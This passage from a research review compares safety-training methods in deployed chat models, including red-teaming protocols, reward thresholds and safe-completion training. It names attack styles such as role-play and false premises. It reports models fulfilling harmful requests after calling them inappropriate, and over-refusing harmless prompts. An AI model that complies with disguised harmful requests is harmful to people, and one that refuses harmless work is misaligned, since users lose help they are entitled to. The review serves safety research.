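None of the four studies tested the finished models against people or programs that adapted their attacks to the models' answers, so they do not show how well a constraint works against a determined attacker. The evidence on over-refusal is also limited. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the new model was safer than the Safe RLHF model without refusing more harmless requests, at least on the XSTest prompts. Human reviewers found that it responded appropriately to 225 of the 250 harmless prompts and correctly refused 191 of the 200 harmful ones, compared with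 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF.

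## What developers of deployed models have reported

The experiments with constraints used small research models, most with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Companies with widely used chat models have reported using parts of the InstructGPT proposal. Meta and the South Korean company NAVER Cloud both had people attack their current models and trained on the results. Meta and OpenAI used a looser form of the proposed limits on harm, scoring safety and helpfulness separately and combining the two scores with fixed rules. Neither company reports using a Lagrange multiplier.

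### How annotators attack and correct HyperCLOVA X

NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) covers a family of models for Korean and English that the company offers through a chat service and to businesses. Its protocol for collecting safety data is close to what Ouyang and colleagues suggested:

1. An annotator starts with a topic, such as illegal activities, and a method of attack, such as role-playing or a false premise. The annotator plans a scenario and opens a conversation with several HyperCLOVA X models at once.
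2. The annotator gives each reply an overall score from 0 to 7 that reflects both harmlessness and helpfulness. When replies are about equally safe, the more helpful one scores higher.
3. If no reply earns a perfect score, the annotator writes one that is safe, helpful and correct.
4. The conversation continues from the most harmful reply, for up to seven turns.

The scores become ranked pairs for the reward model and the rewritten replies become demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, so a single attack can supply both kinds of training data.

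The rewriting step addresses a problem Bai and colleagues had at Anthropic, where the assistant never learned sophisticated replies to harmful requests. NAVER's annotators write those replies themselves, following instructions to offer objective information or an alternative instead of a flat refusal.

HyperCLOVA X was trained with adversarial data collection but without constrained optimisation. It uses a single reward model, with no separate cost model. The reward model learns from annotators' overall scores, so the annotators decide how much harm should count against usefulness. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward with an ordinary KL penalty.

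Across 305 held-out attack conversations, attacks succeeded 5.93% of the time against the smaller HyperCLOVA X model and 7.42% against the larger one. NAVER Cloud had translated and revised these attacks from the collection that Ganguli and colleagues released in 2022, so nobody had adapted them to the models being tested. The company's red teamers rated the smaller model's safety at 4.21 out of 7, close to GPT-4's 4.23, and the larger model's at 3.82. Without a matching version trained on no attack data for comparison, these figures don't measure how much the protocol helped.

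### Llama 2 before and after red teaming

Meta published more about the effect of its training in *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of openly released models, including chat versions with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought would provoke unsafe behaviour, guided by a list of risks and a list of attack styles that included misspelling, metaphor, role-play and false premises. A false premise had led to InstructGPT's answer about eating socks.

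Meta used adversarial prompts at every stage of training; the InstructGPT proposal had left open which stages should use them. Annotators wrote safe answers for the model to imitate, then compared the model's own answers to train a safety reward model. Meta also used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. The team stopped collecting written answers after a few thousand because the model's safe answers were already often more detailed than the average annotator's.

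More than 350 people also took part in red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They found that early versions tended to give unsafe answers without noting any problem. Slightly later versions would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it anyway, a failure that Dai and colleagues also found in Beaver-v1. Asking for a song or a story also reliably produced harmful content. Meta analysed each exercise and used the resulting data in further training.

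For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that triggered a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour over several rounds. Finding one failure took about 33 minutes at first and about 2 hours 13 minutes later. This improvement is larger than the doubling that Ziegler and colleagues measured in their randomised, blind comparison, but the evidence is weaker because Meta's figure comes from successive exercises during development, and changes in the attackers or their methods could have affected it.

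Meta also tested each new version on prompts that had made earlier versions fail. On average, the new version resisted 90% of them. This shows that training fixed most known failures, but not whether it fixed similar ones that nobody had found.

A more direct comparison used two intermediate versions of the model, only one of which had adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage. That version had higher safety scores and far fewer responses near the bottom of the scale, while its helpfulness scores held steady. But the scores came from Meta's own reward models, which also guided the training, so some of the gain could reflect overoptimisation. The comparison also lacked a version trained on the same number of ordinary safety prompts.

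In another experiment, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varied the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. Average safety scores rose with each increase, while average helpfulness scores stayed level. Refusals of harmless requests also increased but stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Evidently, a problem that affects only a few kinds of request may not show up in an average helpfulness score.

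### Llama 2's threshold rule

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because a single model might struggle with both. Its team had also tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, reinforcement learning used

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

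The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The team then rescaled this reward and subtracted a KL penalty.

The cut-off resembles a constraint on each response. If a very useful answer has a safety score of 0.14, its usefulness adds nothing to its reward. Safe answers to other prompts cannot offset the low score, whereas they could under Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. However, the rule changes only the reward. It does not limit how often the trained model may give unsafe answers, and it has no multiplier that increases the penalty if they remain common.

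Near the cut-off, the rule can also favour the less safe of two answers. Suppose one answer to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14, and another has a safety score of 0.16 but a helpfulness score of 0.10. The first gets a reward of 0.14 and the second gets 0.10, so training favours the first. A formal constraint would reject the first answer before comparing helpfulness.

The protection also depends on the accuracy of the safety model. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the 45% it missed would be rewarded for helpfulness alone. The tags reduce this risk because tagged prompts do not rely on the cut-off, but somebody has to recognise in advance which prompts are most likely to elicit unsafe responses.

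The separate safety reward model was only slightly better at judging safety than the helpfulness model. It picked the response that annotators considered safer 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the helpfulness model, which probably did so well because its training data included some safety comparisons. Many of these comparisons were close calls, and when annotators considered one response significantly safer, the safety model agreed 94.3% of the time. The gap between the models was wider on helpfulness comparisons, at 63.2% for the helpfulness model and 56.2% for the safety model.

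### Multiplying helpfulness by safety in GPT-5

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a different rule, which OpenAI used in training GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending largely on the user's apparent intent, which made them easy to mislead. The company's o3 model gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question sounded technical, but refused to give the same information when slightly different wording made the question sound more suspicious.

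The newer method, called safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. One reward model gives each response a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

OpenAI multiplies a response's usefulness score by a safety score, $s$. A response that severely violates its written safety rules has $s = 0$, so it receives no reward however useful it is. Leike and colleagues worried in 2018 that an agent could find a reward large enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. Multiplication prevents this for the worst responses, provided the safety model scores them correctly, and there is no penalty weight to tune.

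An answer that slightly breaks the rules can still get a higher reward than a safe one. Suppose a detailed answer has $h = 0.9$ and a minor violation lowers its safety score to $s = 0.6$. Its reward is 0.54, while a safe overview with $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ has a reward of 0.50. Under a strict constraint, the overview would be chosen because the detailed answer would not be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues reduce this problem by defining helpfulness to include indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative. Suppose a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$, while a fairly serious violation has $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.2$. The violation earns 0.18 and the refusal 0.10. If the refusal includes useful alternatives that raise $h$ to 0.4, it earns 0.40, more than the violation. A refusal with no helpfulness would earn zero, the same as the most dangerous answer.

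The following table compares these rules with the formal constraint in Safe RLHF:

| Model | How harm affects the reward | Can usefulness outweigh harm within one response? | Stated limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | Annotators include it in one overall score | Depends on the annotators' scores | None |
| Llama 2 | The safety score replaces the helpfulness score on tagged prompts and below the cut-off | Only on untagged prompts, above the cut-off | A cut-off for each response, on untagged prompts |
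| GPT-5 | The safety score multiplies the helpfulness score | Yes, unless the safety score is zero | None |
| Safe RLHF's Beaver models | Training subtracts the cost, weighted by a multiplier | Yes, while the average cost stays within the limit | A limit on average cost |

### OpenAI's matched comparison

Yuan and colleagues tested the method more carefully than most developers do in their reports. They trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The models had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise identical training. The team tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model judged the responses.

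The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on harmless and openly malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues thought the additional failures were probably less severe.

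Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety rules then compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and the share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These ratings are good evidence for the method as a whole, since the reviewers used their own idea of harm. They do not show how much the multiplication rule contributed, because safe-completion training also changes the demonstrations that the model imitates.

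The comparison is not evidence for or against adversarial data collection, since both models received the same amount of safety training. The test prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, so they are more realistic than most research datasets, but nobody wrote them to defeat these particular models.

### Meta's mixture of judges

Meta researchers have also worked on formal constraints. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO) for training one model on many tasks at once. According to its abstract, developers often choose the weights for different rewards by intuition, and these weights do not generalise. Dai and colleagues had made a similar case against fixed weights for harm.

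CGPO uses a "mixture of judges", some of them written rules and others language models, to check whether each response meets a set of conditions. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), which builds on CGPO, states the problem as

$$\max_\pi\; E\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big((x,y) \in \Sigma\big) > 0, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

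where $\Sigma$ contains the prompts and responses that satisfy every condition. The KL term is a limit here instead of a penalty. Taken literally, the condition on $\Sigma$ is extremely weak, because a policy that passed the judges once in a million responses would meet it. Any real protection has to come from how the training algorithm treats responses that fail.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of training methods, describes that step as "constrained policy optimization via stratification", meaning that it sorts responses into groups rather than adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. The survey reports improvements over standard RLHF algorithms of 7.4% on a test of general chat and 12.5% on a test of technical and reasoning questions, along with gains in mathematics and coding. It presents the constraints mainly as a defence against reward hacking. These results suggest that constraints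 can help a large developer train a general model, but they do not measure harm.

CGPO is a research method, and its publication does not show that Meta used it in a released product. Among the released models discussed here, Llama 2, HyperCLOVA X and GPT-5 all used other rules, so their developers' accounts contain no example of a Lagrangian constraint on harm in a deployed model. Other developers may have used one without publishing the details.

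### Harm through tools

A model that can run code or send messages may do harm before it writes a final answer. The published training methods for these three models mainly concern harmful text. Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's two reward models as scoring only the prompt and the final response, so a harmful action that did not show in the response would not affect the reward. To extend either remedy to tool use, developers would have to attack the model while it works on a task and score its actions as well as its answer.

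*Llama 2* reported that Meta's chat model could work out how to use a sequence of tools without being trained to do so, and the team called for more red teaming of tool use. NAVER Cloud listed integrating outside tools as future work.

### How practitioners build attack collections

Developers also use attacks that others collected. Meta trained its safety reward model partly on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and NAVER Cloud adapted Anthropic's attacks for testing. The quality of public collections can therefore affect deployed models as well as academic ones.

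For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Ten reused existing datasets and often inherited the original creators' definition of harm. One participant found that *BeaverTails*, a dataset by members of the Safe RLHF team, listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that most were rewordings of the same few. Another noticed similar repetition in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Because of this repetition, a large dataset may cover only a few kinds of failure.

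Nineteen of the 22 worked on single prompts and three on longer conversations, although attacks over several turns have often been more successful. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One participant said that judging instructions for making poison gas would require a professional, since a response can sound dangerous without being accurate enough to use. A cost model trained on labels from people without professional expertise could penalise harmless nonsense and miss a real danger.

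The study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues is better evidence about public datasets than about company practice. Fifteen participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part. Much red teaming at companies is also confidential. Meta's red team, which included lawyers and security specialists, had a wider range of expertise than the academic teams in the interviews.

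### Why deployment figures cannot isolate either remedy

Developers change many things between one model and the next. After fine-tuning, the share of toxic responses from the largest Llama 2 model fell from 24.60% to 0.01% on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language. That training included adversarial prompts and a separate safety reward, as well as ordinary demonstrations, helpfulness training and context distillation, in which the model first answers with an added instruction to be safe, then learns to give the same answer without the instruction. The published figures are not enough to work out how much each method contributed to the fall.

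The size of the gain in OpenAI's results depends on which models are compared. The reviewers rated 90% of responses safe for GPT-5's reasoning version and 85% for o3, a gain of five percentage points. The gain was three points for the matched pair, which differed only in safety training. The additional two points could come from GPT-5's other improvements, or from a stronger model learning safe completions better, as Yuan and colleagues suggest.

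Filters and monitoring also make failure rates harder to interpret once a model is in use. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of risky requests, and its developer adds a filter that blocks 80% of those answers. Users would receive harmful answers to 2% of risky requests, although the model had not changed. NAVER Cloud kept monitoring for unforeseen risks after launch and updated its categories of harm, so failure rates from before and after an update may not measure the same thing. Ziegler and colleagues also found with their classifier that a low failure rate on familiar attacks does not guarantee a low rate on new ones.

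Developers also choose which results to publish. Meta reported the fall from 1.8 to 0.45 violations per hour as an example from one model size, so readers cannot tell whether the other sizes improved as much. A company has little reason to publish a red-teaming round that achieved nothing, or a constraint that made its model worse. Matched pairs like OpenAI's would be far more informative, especially if a developer trained one model on attacks against the model's current version and the other on the same number of ordinary safety prompts.
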